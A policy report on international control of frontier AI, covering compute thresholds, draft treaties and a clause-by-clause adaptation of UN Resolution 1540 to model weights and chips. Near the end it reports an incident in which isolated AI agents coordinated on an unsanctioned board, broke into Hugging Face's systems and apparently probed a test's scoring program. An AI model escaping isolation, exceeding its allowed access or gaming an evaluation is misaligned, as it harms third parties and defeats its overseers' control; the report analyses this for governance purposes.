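
Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train in 2025 would take 10²² FLOP a little over four years later, and the 16 chips that once needed two years to train it could do so in about a week. Progress is uneven. The same researchers estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of seven.

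A fixed compute threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to catch. It also covers a growing number of ordinary commercial models as companies buy more chips. The estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train GPT-4 was exceptional when OpenAI released the model in 2023, but it no longer is.

Developers can also train across several sites, which lets them avoid the large buildings that inspectors can find. In 2024, a project trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on computers on several continents that exchanged results only about every 38 minutes. It used one trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, about one fifty-fifth of the figure for V3. The methods have since improved, but frontier companies still build enormous clusters, which suggests that scattered training remains less efficient. Rules that count linked sites together, as the American one does,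 are a partial answer, because they work only if someone can detect the links.

Heavy computing after a model's initial training is harder to count. Developers can improve a finished model with further training, as DeepSeek did to turn V3 into R1. This greatly improved the model's reasoning with a modest addition of compute, bringing the total to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A rule can count that extra training, but a model can also do better by working longer on each problem, which involves no training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active weight, so one million attempts of 20,000 tokens each with V3 would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of its training compute. A limit on training compute doesn't cover this use, and a limit on running models low enough to cover it would also cover every popular chatbot. Controls on owning and renting chips work better here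 because they apply regardless of what the chips are doing.

Distillation lets a developer pass a large model's abilities to a smaller one whose training compute is below the threshold. If the developer trained the large model itself, it would still have to report that run, provided that the reporting duty applies at training and not only at release. If the developer instead trained the smaller model on answers from another company's service, the large training run took place elsewhere, perhaps years earlier and in another country. Regulators could count the compute used to produce those answers toward the smaller model's total, but this amount might be small.

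### Revising the number

Supporters of thresholds reply that governments can change them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts meet regularly to do so, and points out that the European Commission can already update the EU's threshold without the full Parliament's approval. The experts would use capability tests to choose the new threshold. If developers reached last year's best scores with a third of the compute, the experts could cut the threshold to a third of its previous level.

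If compute decides which models regulators examine, regulators could also test a sample of models below the threshold to check whether the threshold is still right. This is a better use of tests than relying on them alone, because a test for dangerous abilities can miss a danger that nobody thought of. A broad set of tests can still show that developers are getting more capability from the same amount of compute.

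Lowering the threshold helps only to a point. Each cut brings in more universities and small companies, and a threshold low enough to stop every harmful small model would disrupt a great deal of harmless work. Scher and colleagues accept that if efficiency kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips and very hard to check. Without such restrictions, compute controls can delay the spread of a given capability but not prevent it permanently.

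An international agreement should at least keep the compute threshold out of its main text and let a technical body change it. States took almost eleven years to bring the 2005 Amendment to the nuclear security convention into force. If changing a compute threshold took that long and efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than a hundred thousandfold before the new threshold took effect.

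## Draft agreements for controlling frontier AI

Most of the detailed proposals for an international agreement on frontier AI would limit computing power, since inspectors can count chips but not copies of a model's weights. The proposals differ on which countries would take part, how much training to allow and what members would get in return. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared three broad strategies: keeping the technology from spreading, having states verify each other's restraint, and giving one international project a monopoly. They concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

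The table compares four later designs: Scher and colleagues' proposed halt on superintelligence, Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, Al Ramiah and colleagues' "Compute Pause Button", and Gomes's plan to keep weights open and monitor the chips that run them. All four are researchers' proposals and have no legal force.

| | Halt on superintelligence | Secure Chips Agreement | Compute Pause Button | Open weights, monitored chips |
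|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | Imports of the most advanced chips | Training above a compute ceiling | Heavy computing on chips that cannot prove what they are running |
| Who joins | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | States with certified AI rules | All states | Countries with and without advanced chips |
| Who checks | Inspectors, and each side's intelligence services | An international AI agency | Auditors of supply chains and computing records | An agency like the IAEA, using signed records from chips |
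| What a violator faces | Sanctions, then disruption of its AI projects | Loss of chip imports | Seized chips and fines | Limits on computing, and civil liability |
| What members gain | Assurance that rivals have stopped, and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Advanced chips and shared research | Protection from dangerous training elsewhere | Models they can download and adapt |
| How it ends, or how a state leaves | Ends once AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous | A state that drops its rules loses its chip supply | Temporary halt, with a ceiling that experts can revise | A state that leaves keeps the weights it has downloaded |

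### A ceiling on training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of human extinction from AI. Their draft of November 2025 would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers know how to control it. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. The draft therefore restricts governments and well-run companies as well as the terrorists and smugglers targeted by Resolution 1540.

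The paper's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft sets low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the ceiling too high could be disastrous. The ceiling is slightly below the compute used to train some recent near-frontier models, such as DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴). The paper also expects better methods to make a model trained at the ceiling more capable, perhaps much more, by the time an agreement takes effect. Members could change both thresholds later.

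Because better methods would gradually undermine the ceiling, the draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues worry especially about discoveries that would make fine-tuning far more effective, because they might come with little warning. Inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved methods, interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues consider the interviews and whistleblowing manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But this is the part of the draft that a government could most easily evade, because a new training method can begin as a few pages of mathematics.

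Chips are easier to police. Members would have to find existing AI chips through company records, power data, intelligence and surprise inspections, then move any group larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent into monitored facilities. The paper rejects voluntary registration because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Tracking only new chips would not be enough either, since the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

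A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections under an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips so they could tell whether operators were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace some of this access. Both countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other. The proposal acknowledges that these measures could leak sensitive information.

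Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that letting countries keep their chips makes it easier to break out of the agreement. A government that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at 40 per cent of peak speed could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might make a breakout take a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to preserve those services, so their plan depends on other governments reacting within weeks.

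### Chips in return for rules

Belfield wrote his proposal in September 2024 and published it online in July 2025. Under its Secure Chips Agreement, a state could import the most advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its rules for frontier developers. He models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons.

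The agreement would develop in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity and an entry in a register. Suppliers would then record every change of owner, and auditors would check chips at random. Later chips would have built-in security features. Meanwhile, each government would need its own rules on frontier training, which could eventually require companies to get official approval before releasing a risky model.

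Belfield also proposes that governments set stricter security standards for model weights over time. If the International AI Agency made those standards a condition of certification, a country whose companies protected weights poorly could lose its supply of chips, a penalty with no equivalent in Resolution 1540.

The penalty depends on a few countries continuing to control the chip supply. Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep growing and estimates that a run in 2030 could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. At that scale, few countries could do without imported chips. He accepts that the plan would be much less attractive if developers needed far less computing power or could spread training across many sites.

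### An atomic agency for AI

Like the IAEA, Belfield's agency would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that members follow the rules. It would build on the existing network of national AI safety institutes, starting with tests of frontier models and only later trying out audits and inspections of data centres. Gomes also wants an institution that does a similar job to the IAEA, but not an exact copy.

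According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, twenty countries and the European Union called in autumn 2026 for keeping AI under human control, possibly through a global oversight body. The United States, China and India did not sign. The column recommends IAEA-style inspections only for the most capable systems, with national laws, safety tests and incident reports covering the rest. That would keep the inspection agency small, but it would still have to inspect American and Chinese companies.

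The IAEA is a less encouraging model for an AI agency than its supporters suggest, because the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their own facilities it may inspect. An AI agency with the same arrangement would inspect dozens of countries that cannot train a frontier model but would have only limited access to the two countries that lead the field.

### A pause button

In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues proposed a global system that could halt training above a set amount of compute. They did not specify the amount, but mentioned 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure common in regulatory proposals. The system would combine three kinds of control: limits built into the hardware, records that trace chips and customers, and laws on making and exporting chips.

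Suppose a company wanted to build a cluster for a training run above the compute ceiling. Export and production rules would limit how many chips it could buy. Sellers would check its identity and enter the chips in a register. The chips might work only in small fixed groups, or stop working without a new licence. Auditors would later compare the register with the chips on site and their usage records, and the state could seize chips or fine the company.

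The paper compares the combination of hardware limits and audits to income tax, where employers withhold some tax before workers are paid and auditors look for the rest afterwards. Both steps are needed because hardware limits can fail unnoticed if nobody audits the chips, and audits alone may discover a forbidden model only after the company has trained it.

The Pause Button proposal acknowledges that some of the hardware is not ready, and it does not assume that governments have the political will to use such hardware. A hardware limit would also do little about chips already in use, which Scher and colleagues would put under inspection. The proposal is best seen as a set of tools that either of the first two agreements could use.

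### Open weights on monitored chips

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, designed his April 2026 proposal to keep users out of unsupervised channels. One way is a monitored cloud service with subsidised access. He expects this to keep more activity visible to auditors, though determined evaders would still leave.

Gomes prefers to let developers publish weights and to build the safeguards into the hardware. A chip could produce a signed record of what it was running, and a chip without such a record could do only a limited amount of computing. He also proposes safety tests before release, international incident reports and legal liability for companies that deploy modified models. He finds that no single kind of safeguard covers every threat, since liability, for example, may deter a company but will not deter a terrorist.

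This design gives poorer countries the most but is the hardest to enforce. Older chips cannot produce the records, and people can already run compressed models on consumer hardware. The system could catch someone using thousands of new chips to retrain a published model, but not someone using an old machine and little compute to remove its safeguards. It would therefore be a poor way to control the few models dangerous enough for a mandate to cover, although it could suit the many less dangerous ones.

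### Whether rivals would accept checks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, and proposed slowing down instead. Scher and colleagues partly agree that a halt is infeasible. In 2025 they found that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to accept one, but they expect leaders who come to believe in the danger to change their minds.

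Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published in Just Security, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China. The sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), proposes verifiable, independently auditable constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI.

Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a country values mutual restraint at 3, a race with its rival at 1, and holding back while the rival races at 0. Suppose it values racing alone at only 2, because the winner might lose control of its own system. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so the country should hold back when it thinks *p* is above one half.

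If racing alone is worth 4, the country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Trust alone will not change that, but inspections might. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability *d*, and the rival then starts racing too. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is worth 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once *d* is above one third.

That threshold is easy to meet when detecting a cluster of 100,000 chips, but could be hard to meet when detecting secret research. The calculation also assumes that inspectors detect cheating early enough for the rival to catch up. Martin and Kelly's case for restraint is therefore strongest for large training runs, and for governments that fear what they might build themselves.

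*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation would preserve the balance of power. A country that believes it has a comfortable lead may see less reason to agree.

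American views of that lead are a serious obstacle. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If the required lead keeps growing, there will never be a good time to negotiate. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. China would probably reject terms that looked designed to preserve an American lead.

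Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, reports that the American and Chinese governments increasingly treat AI safety as a strategic issue while trusting each other less. It notes that some people in Washington saw China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as a response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains.

The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 has no enforcement or verification, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. It could still be useful. Scher and colleagues would also start with transparency and confidence-building before moving to binding limits, as earlier arms control agreements did.

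### Binding states outside the club

Even if the United States and China agreed to pause, other countries could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up. A treaty would not bind countries outside it, so members would have to offer them rewards or apply pressure.

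The paper predicts that most countries would follow the two powers in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Those that refused would lose access to chips and chip-making equipment, and could face sanctions and visa bans. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. That could include sabotage or even military strikes, but the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Smaller countries seem unlikely to join an agreement that left such decisions to Washington and Beijing.

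Belfield's proposal relies on withholding chips, which is less dangerous. This would work well against a country with no chip industry but badly against China, which the club would most need to influence.

Countries without chips or frontier laboratories could instead use access to their markets as leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. Market access could put pressure on a company that sells subscriptions worldwide, but it would have little effect on a military laboratory or a developer that gives its weights away.

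### Who stays ahead

Gomes objects that restrictions would deepen an already severe inequality. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. The two countries also have 49 of the 101 public cloud regions that offer AI chips.

The price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. But Gomes points out that a country that can run a foreign model cheaply still cannot train its own. If it gets that model through a commercial service, it depends on a foreign platform instead of foreign chips.

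The objection applies differently to each design. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, existing suppliers would decide who could catch up, unless the agency were independent of them. Belfield replies that the agency would share research and benefits as well as enforce rules. This answers the objection only if members can hold the agency to that commitment, because a country that met its own obligations could otherwise still be left waiting for chips.

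A training ceiling would reduce some inequalities. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, a cluster of 2,048 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 17 days, so many middle-income countries could afford to train the largest permitted model. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead in developing new models. But companies could keep using their existing models, including ones trained far above the ceiling. A newcomer could not lawfully train a model as capable as those until training methods improved, and the draft restricts research that would improve them.

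The authors also answer the wider complaint that their agreement would concentrate power. They expect that without it, a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control. An agreement would give governments time to prevent that. This reply works for readers who think superintelligence is close, but others will see two governments gaining lasting control over everyone else's research to guard against a distant danger.

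### What an agreement is for

A government deciding whether to join will also want to know when the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines this question for a compute ceiling that China and NATO members have signed. Finke surveyed eight earlier treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement, and found that none lists conditions that would end the treaty entirely. They mainly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal has been reached.

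Governments could accept the same ceiling on AI for different reasons, which would make it harder to agree on conditions for raising it. One might fear extinction, while others worry about engineered pandemics, military instability or unemployment. Better safety research could satisfy the first government but leave the others unwilling to raise the ceiling. Companies would also have a strong financial motive to meet any conditions on paper without reducing the danger.

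Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they track the danger, how much freedom they leave to governments, how easily members can verify them, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully, in that order of importance. The order is debatable, because two rivals who cannot agree whether a condition has been met will quarrel over it, however accurate it is in principle.

A fixed expiry date for the limits is easy to verify but isn't tied to the level of danger. Developers who expected the limits to lapse could also spend the waiting period preparing to race. An expert council could judge the danger directly, for example by estimating the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might reject its priorities or its caution. They could instead ask the council to judge whether a list of technical problems had been solved, such as proving mathematically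 that a system meets its safety requirements. That would leave less room for argument, but developers might solve every problem on the list and still miss a danger that isn't on it.

Scher and colleagues would end the halt only when several conditions were met, including a safety research field with years of proven success and a consensus that its methods work, but they leave the details open. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development safely. This is sensible because governments could sign without first settling the hardest scientific questions. But they would not know what the organisation would later require, and its voting rules could matter more than anything in the original text.

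### Leaving early

Omitting an exit clause does not necessarily make a treaty harder to leave. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can still withdraw if all the parties consent, if the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or if the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. In rare cases, a state can also rely on a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke suggests that an outsider catching up with the leading members might count as such a change. Members would then be arguing over whether withdrawal was legal just as the leaders were losing their advantage.

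Finke would allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The figure comes from a scenario in which an outsider has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond as the site opened. The period is short by treaty standards, since only about 28 per cent of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had shorter ones.

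The remaining members would want more time. A departing country that already had 100,000 H100s could spend the notice period preparing, then complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its release from the limits. The agreement would need to keep inspectors at the country's sites until the last day of the notice period, and give the other members the right to suspend their own limits when the departing country's limits end.

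## Resolution 1540 rewritten for AI, clause by clause

Resolution 1540 does not mention AI, but it already covers some misuse of AI. Paragraph 2 requires every state to outlaw helping a terrorist group make a nerve agent, whatever tool the helper uses, so it covers fine-tuning a model for that purpose. It is less clear whether states must also guard a general-purpose model that nobody has misused.

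### Weights on a national list

Whether Resolution 1540 covers AI model weights depends on its definition of "related materials". The definition includes technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a state lists weights that could be used this way, the resolution probably covers them. Paragraph 3 would then require the state to account for the weights, secure them and control their export. The state would not have to ban private possession.

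The United States listed weights as technology on its export control list, under entry 4E091, from January 2025 to November 2026. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that no existing model met the criteria when it issued the rule, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. Once a model did, the United States arguably had a duty under Resolution 1540 to control its weights. The Commerce Department's promise in May 2025 not to enforce the rule would then be hard to reconcile with paragraph 3, which requires states to "take and enforce" controls. Any such duty ended when the Bureau deleted the entry. It gives other countries little protection, because a government can end it by editing its own list.

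The American entry did not clearly bind other countries, either. On the broadest reading of the definition, all 193 UN members had to guard the weights because the United States had listed them, but few governments would accept that for AI.

A government can also control a model without listing it, as the Commerce Department did with its June 2026 order to Anthropic. The order relied on one power over emerging technologies and another over items that might reach foreign military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. It applied only to Anthropic, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes it as an unpublished letter. Other governments cannot read the letter, so it is hardly a national control list and probably did not turn either model into related material.

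The case for chips is stronger because the United States still lists the most advanced ones, and weapon designers have long used powerful computers to simulate nuclear explosions. But paragraph 3 covers controls on items and on the services connected with their export, such as financing and transport. Renting out computing time does not fit either description well.

Supplier groups' lists offer another route, but a narrow one. According to a 2026 SIPRI analysis by Kolja Brockmann, these lists usually control software specially designed or modified for a listed item, and technology only if the item needs it to reach its controlled performance. Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an engineer who writes software to detect faults in equipment that makes controlled materials. Sharing that software could count as a technology transfer, even though the same techniques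 have many civilian uses. A general chatbot would meet neither test, and published software is generally exempt.

Catch-all controls also cover unlisted items destined for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. SIPRI concludes that export controls therefore already apply to AI models sent for such purposes. But these controls apply only if someone knows or suspects the purpose, which is difficult to detect when millions of people use the same model for other things.

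Resolution 1540 is better read as allowing a state to bring some model weights under it by listing them, without requiring any state to do so. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that the resolution does not cover AI at all without an amendment, because states have never treated AI systems as within its scope and "related materials" has always meant things like toxins, chemical precursors and specialised equipment. The point about practice is a good one, but the definition of related materials also includes technology and does not require it to take physical form. In 2016 the Council also encouraged states to control intangible transfers.

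### Proposals about weapons

Punzi and Nicolini both propose extending Resolution 1540 to AI, but they deal mostly with weapons that use AI and much less with who can obtain a model.

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon already counts as a "means of delivery". That seems right, but it covers a missile's guidance system, not a general-purpose model. Punzi also considers AI as a weapon of mass destruction in itself, a category that includes technologies that make traditional weapons easier to produce. A mandate on weights would address that danger. But the category also includes deepfakes and extremist propaganda, and adding those to the resolution would extend it from weapons to political speech.

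Punzi wants the Council to widen the resolution to cover AI's influence on the development and spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with guidelines for states, but does not discuss who may hold weights or rent chips. Punzi also suggests that the resolution excludes dual-use technology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The resolution does exclude dual-use means of delivery, because these must be "specially designed", but it covers dual-use related materials. For example, it covers a veterinary laboratory's anthrax samples, which have a peaceful use, because someone could misuse them.

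Nicolini concentrates on AI-enabled weapons and expressly leaves out AI's role in making weapons of mass destruction. The main example is the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a UN panel, may have chosen and attacked targets in Libya in 2020 without human intervention. The finding remains contested, but even if it is correct, controls on frontier weights would probably not have stopped the drone, because recognising a target in an image takes a much smaller model.

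The paper offers two options. The Council could amend Resolution 1540 to define and cover AI-enabled weapons, machine-learning algorithms and AI tools for hacking, and to require reports on private AI development that affects national security. Or it could adopt a new resolution that would, among other things, require states to control access to cloud-based AI training. This is the closest either author comes to a mandate on compute, but Nicolini does not set a threshold or specify which customers states should refuse. Nicolini also suggests export controls on "high-risk AI models", without defining the risk.

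Broad definitions would quickly cause problems. For example, a duty to control machine-learning algorithms would cover spam filters. Kim recalls that in 2020 the United States tried to control software for analysing satellite images, partly by specifying a common type of neural network. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that the criteria merely described a widely used technique.

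### Eight duties redrafted

A resolution about access would need different wording. The table was drafted for this report, and no government has proposed it. "Covered weights" are weights that a technical body has listed after testing the model, and "covered clusters" are clusters above a compute threshold that the same body can revise.

| Original duty | AI counterpart | What a state would do | What breaks |
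|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (paragraph 2) | No one may hold or transfer covered weights, or train a covered model, without a licence | Pass a licensing law and create criminal offences | Frontier models have many lawful uses, so the ban becomes a system of permissions |
| Accounting (3(a)) | Registers of authorised copies and of chips in covered clusters | Require access logs and serial numbers, and inspect them | The register works for chips but cannot reveal an unregistered copy of weights |
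| Security (3(a) and 3(b)) | Each site must withstand a specified kind of attacker | Set the level and hire specialists to attempt break-ins | The most capable thieves work for other states |
| Borders and networks (3(c)) | States must detect smuggled chips and unauthorised transfers of weights | Train customs officers, and make developers monitor outgoing traffic | Officials cannot recognise weights inside an encrypted file |
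| Export and cloud rental (3(d)) | Licences for sending weights or chips abroad and for renting out covered amounts of compute | Make sellers and cloud companies identify users and owners | Renting moves no goods, and customers can split a job between countries |
| Financing (2 and 3(d)) | No one may fund unlicensed training or buy stolen weights | Extend banks' existing checks to large cloud contracts | A payment for dangerous training looks like any other cloud bill |
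| Penalties (3(d)) | Fines or prison for unlicensed transfers, and sanctions for poor security | Prosecute offenders and withdraw licences | Punishment cannot recover a copy |
| Reporting (4) | Regular reports, and prompt notice of thefts | Tell a UN committee what controls exist and where they failed | States may not know of a theft, and reports can reveal weaknesses |

The prohibition changes the most, because outlawing private possession of frontier weights would close the companies that make them, whereas outlawing private stocks of sarin does not harm legitimate business. The offence therefore has to be acting without a licence. A government could still comply with the text while giving a favoured company a licence on easy terms.

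Export licensing also works differently for AI. Kim explains that officials normally weigh an item's military potential, destination, stated use and end user. With AI, the end user matters most, because a buyer can retrain a model for another purpose and can receive it, or rent chips to build one, without any shipment. One study Kim cites adapted a daytime surveillance model to work at night by training it further on infrared images alone. A buyer's promise to use a model only for civilian work is therefore weak evidence of how they will use it.

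Judging end users, however, is political. Most governments would refuse a licence to a known terrorist group, but they disagree about universities and companies with links to a rival's army. Kim warns that concentrating on end users could shift the focus of Resolution 1540 from non-State actors towards states. The risk is serious for an AI version because current American controls already sort customers largely by the country where they or their owners have their headquarters.

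WilmerHale explains that the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips applies to anyone who possesses them, including a data centre operator that had no part in importing them. The firm also questions whether the Bureau has legal authority for the whole rule, because the Bureau had supported a bill to change the law. An international text should therefore name cloud rental expressly, so that governments do not have to stretch the word "export" in the same way.

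The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, since abandoned, also linked the controls on weights and compute. It classed as a warning sign for cloud companies any request to help train a model whose weights would fall under 4E091 for a company based in certain countries or owned from there. A mandate could require a cloud company that rents out a covered cluster to ask whether the customer intends to produce covered weights and whether it has a licence to hold them.

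Financing controls would help with training but do little about theft. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips for DeepSeek's main V3 run would cost about $5.3 million. A bank could notice a payment of that size from a newly registered company with no sales. A thief who copied finished weights would need only a few chips to run them and might never make a payment large enough to attract attention.

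### Who counts as a non-State actor

The UN Security Council's definition of a non-State actor excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority, so it doesn't cover a licensed company or a state that trains or publishes its own model. It probably doesn't cover an AI agent either, and it may not cover a shell company, depending on who owns it.

A licensed company might follow every condition and still train a model that turns out to be very good at designing pathogens. Because the company acted under lawful authority, the prohibition would not apply to it, but the accounting and security duties would. The state would also need a power, not mentioned in Resolution 1540, to reopen a licence when tests reveal an unforeseen danger.

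In a country with no licensing law, a company's training is legal only because no law forbids it, which may not count as acting under the state's authority. A strict reading of the definition would make every developer in that country a non-State actor. The government would then have to create a licensing system or close its AI companies.

A state that trains a dangerous model is not a non-State actor. A text modelled on paragraph 3 would require it to guard the weights, but would not limit which models it trained or how it used them. Treaties restrict what governments themselves may do with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but no treaty does so for frontier models.

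Publication by a state is a harder case. Paragraph 1 forbids states to give "any form of support" to non-State actors that seek the weapons, and publishing weights helps anyone who downloads them. But a government could reply that it had supported nobody in particular, just as a public library does not support every criminal who reads a chemistry book. The reply is weaker if the government knew from its own tests that the model could help build a weapon. A careful drafter would explicitly forbid states to publish covered weights or authorise anyone else to publish them.

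In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which American government evaluators judged "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" at the time, according to the National Law Review. If a government ordered such a release as national policy, the company would be acting under that government's lawful authority. Publication could also exempt other models from control, as it can under Europe's code. Entry 4E091 similarly excluded closed models trained with less compute than the most powerful published model, according to Mondaq.

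A shell company could get around limits on cloud rental by splitting its order between operators. If a newly registered firm with a stand-in director rented 400 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres, its total of 1,200 would be well above the 758 that the American rule allows, but each rental would be below the limit. The American rule covers access through intermediaries, and the Bureau expects exporters to obtain records of who directly or indirectly owns a data centre's customers, according to the National Law Review. But the rule adds up computing power only across linked sites, so an international version would need a way for operators in different countries to compare customers.

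A shell company owned by criminals is a non-State actor, and the difficulty is finding its owners, but one owned by a foreign army may be acting under that state's lawful authority and so fall outside the definition. A data centre cannot be expected to know which it is dealing with, so the duty should apply to every customer without a licence, whoever owns it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. Agents are programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.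 They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the test's scoring program worked.

An AI agent is not an individual, and in the ordinary legal sense it is probably not an entity either. OpenAI is an entity, and no state had authorised the break-in. But criminal laws on acquiring or transferring forbidden items usually require intent. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

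Suppose the agents had also copied covered weights from a third company. A prohibition modelled on paragraph 2 might not apply to anyone, even though a dangerous file had left its owner's control. The security duty would work better if it required operators to contain their agents, keep logs and answer for what the agents do, whether or not anyone instructed the agents to do it. A 72-hour reporting deadline that began when the operator discovered its role would have started a week after the attack ended, so the victim should have to report as well.

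### The argument in five premises

The case for a universal duty depends on these claims:

1. Access to some model weights, or to enough compute to train such models, is dangerous.
2. States can control that access.
3. States with weak controls create gaps that others can use.
4. A duty on every state would close those gaps.
5. Outsiders can check whether states perform the duty.

The largest public laboratory trial found no clear benefit to beginners from AI, which is evidence against the claim of danger. Supporters of the claim can reply that the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit and did not test hacking. Those limits are enough to justify precautions for the few most capable models, but not to justify requiring a licence for every model that can answer questions about biology.

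The second premise holds for weights for a limited time, because states can control them while a few developers and their cloud companies hold the only copies. Critics can point out that weights are easy to copy unnoticed and that open models soon catch up with closed ones. The premise is stronger for compute, though better training methods will gradually weaken it.

Most countries have no frontier laboratory and few advanced chips, but the trade in rented chips suggests that their laws still matter. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened controls on sales to China, according to the National Law Review. A country can become a gap in international controls within a few years, before its government has written any rules, and weights could move there even faster than chips.

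The fourth premise is the weakest. Under Resolution 1540, many states passed laws without showing that they enforced them, and some never reported at all. A new duty could produce more statutes and leave the same gaps. Defenders can fairly answer that a legal duty still gives ministries a reason to act, donors a reason to help and exporters a standard to cite. But this reply only addresses weak states. Even if every country obeyed it, a duty limited to non-State actors would not restrain capable governments that train, steal or publish dangerous models themselves.

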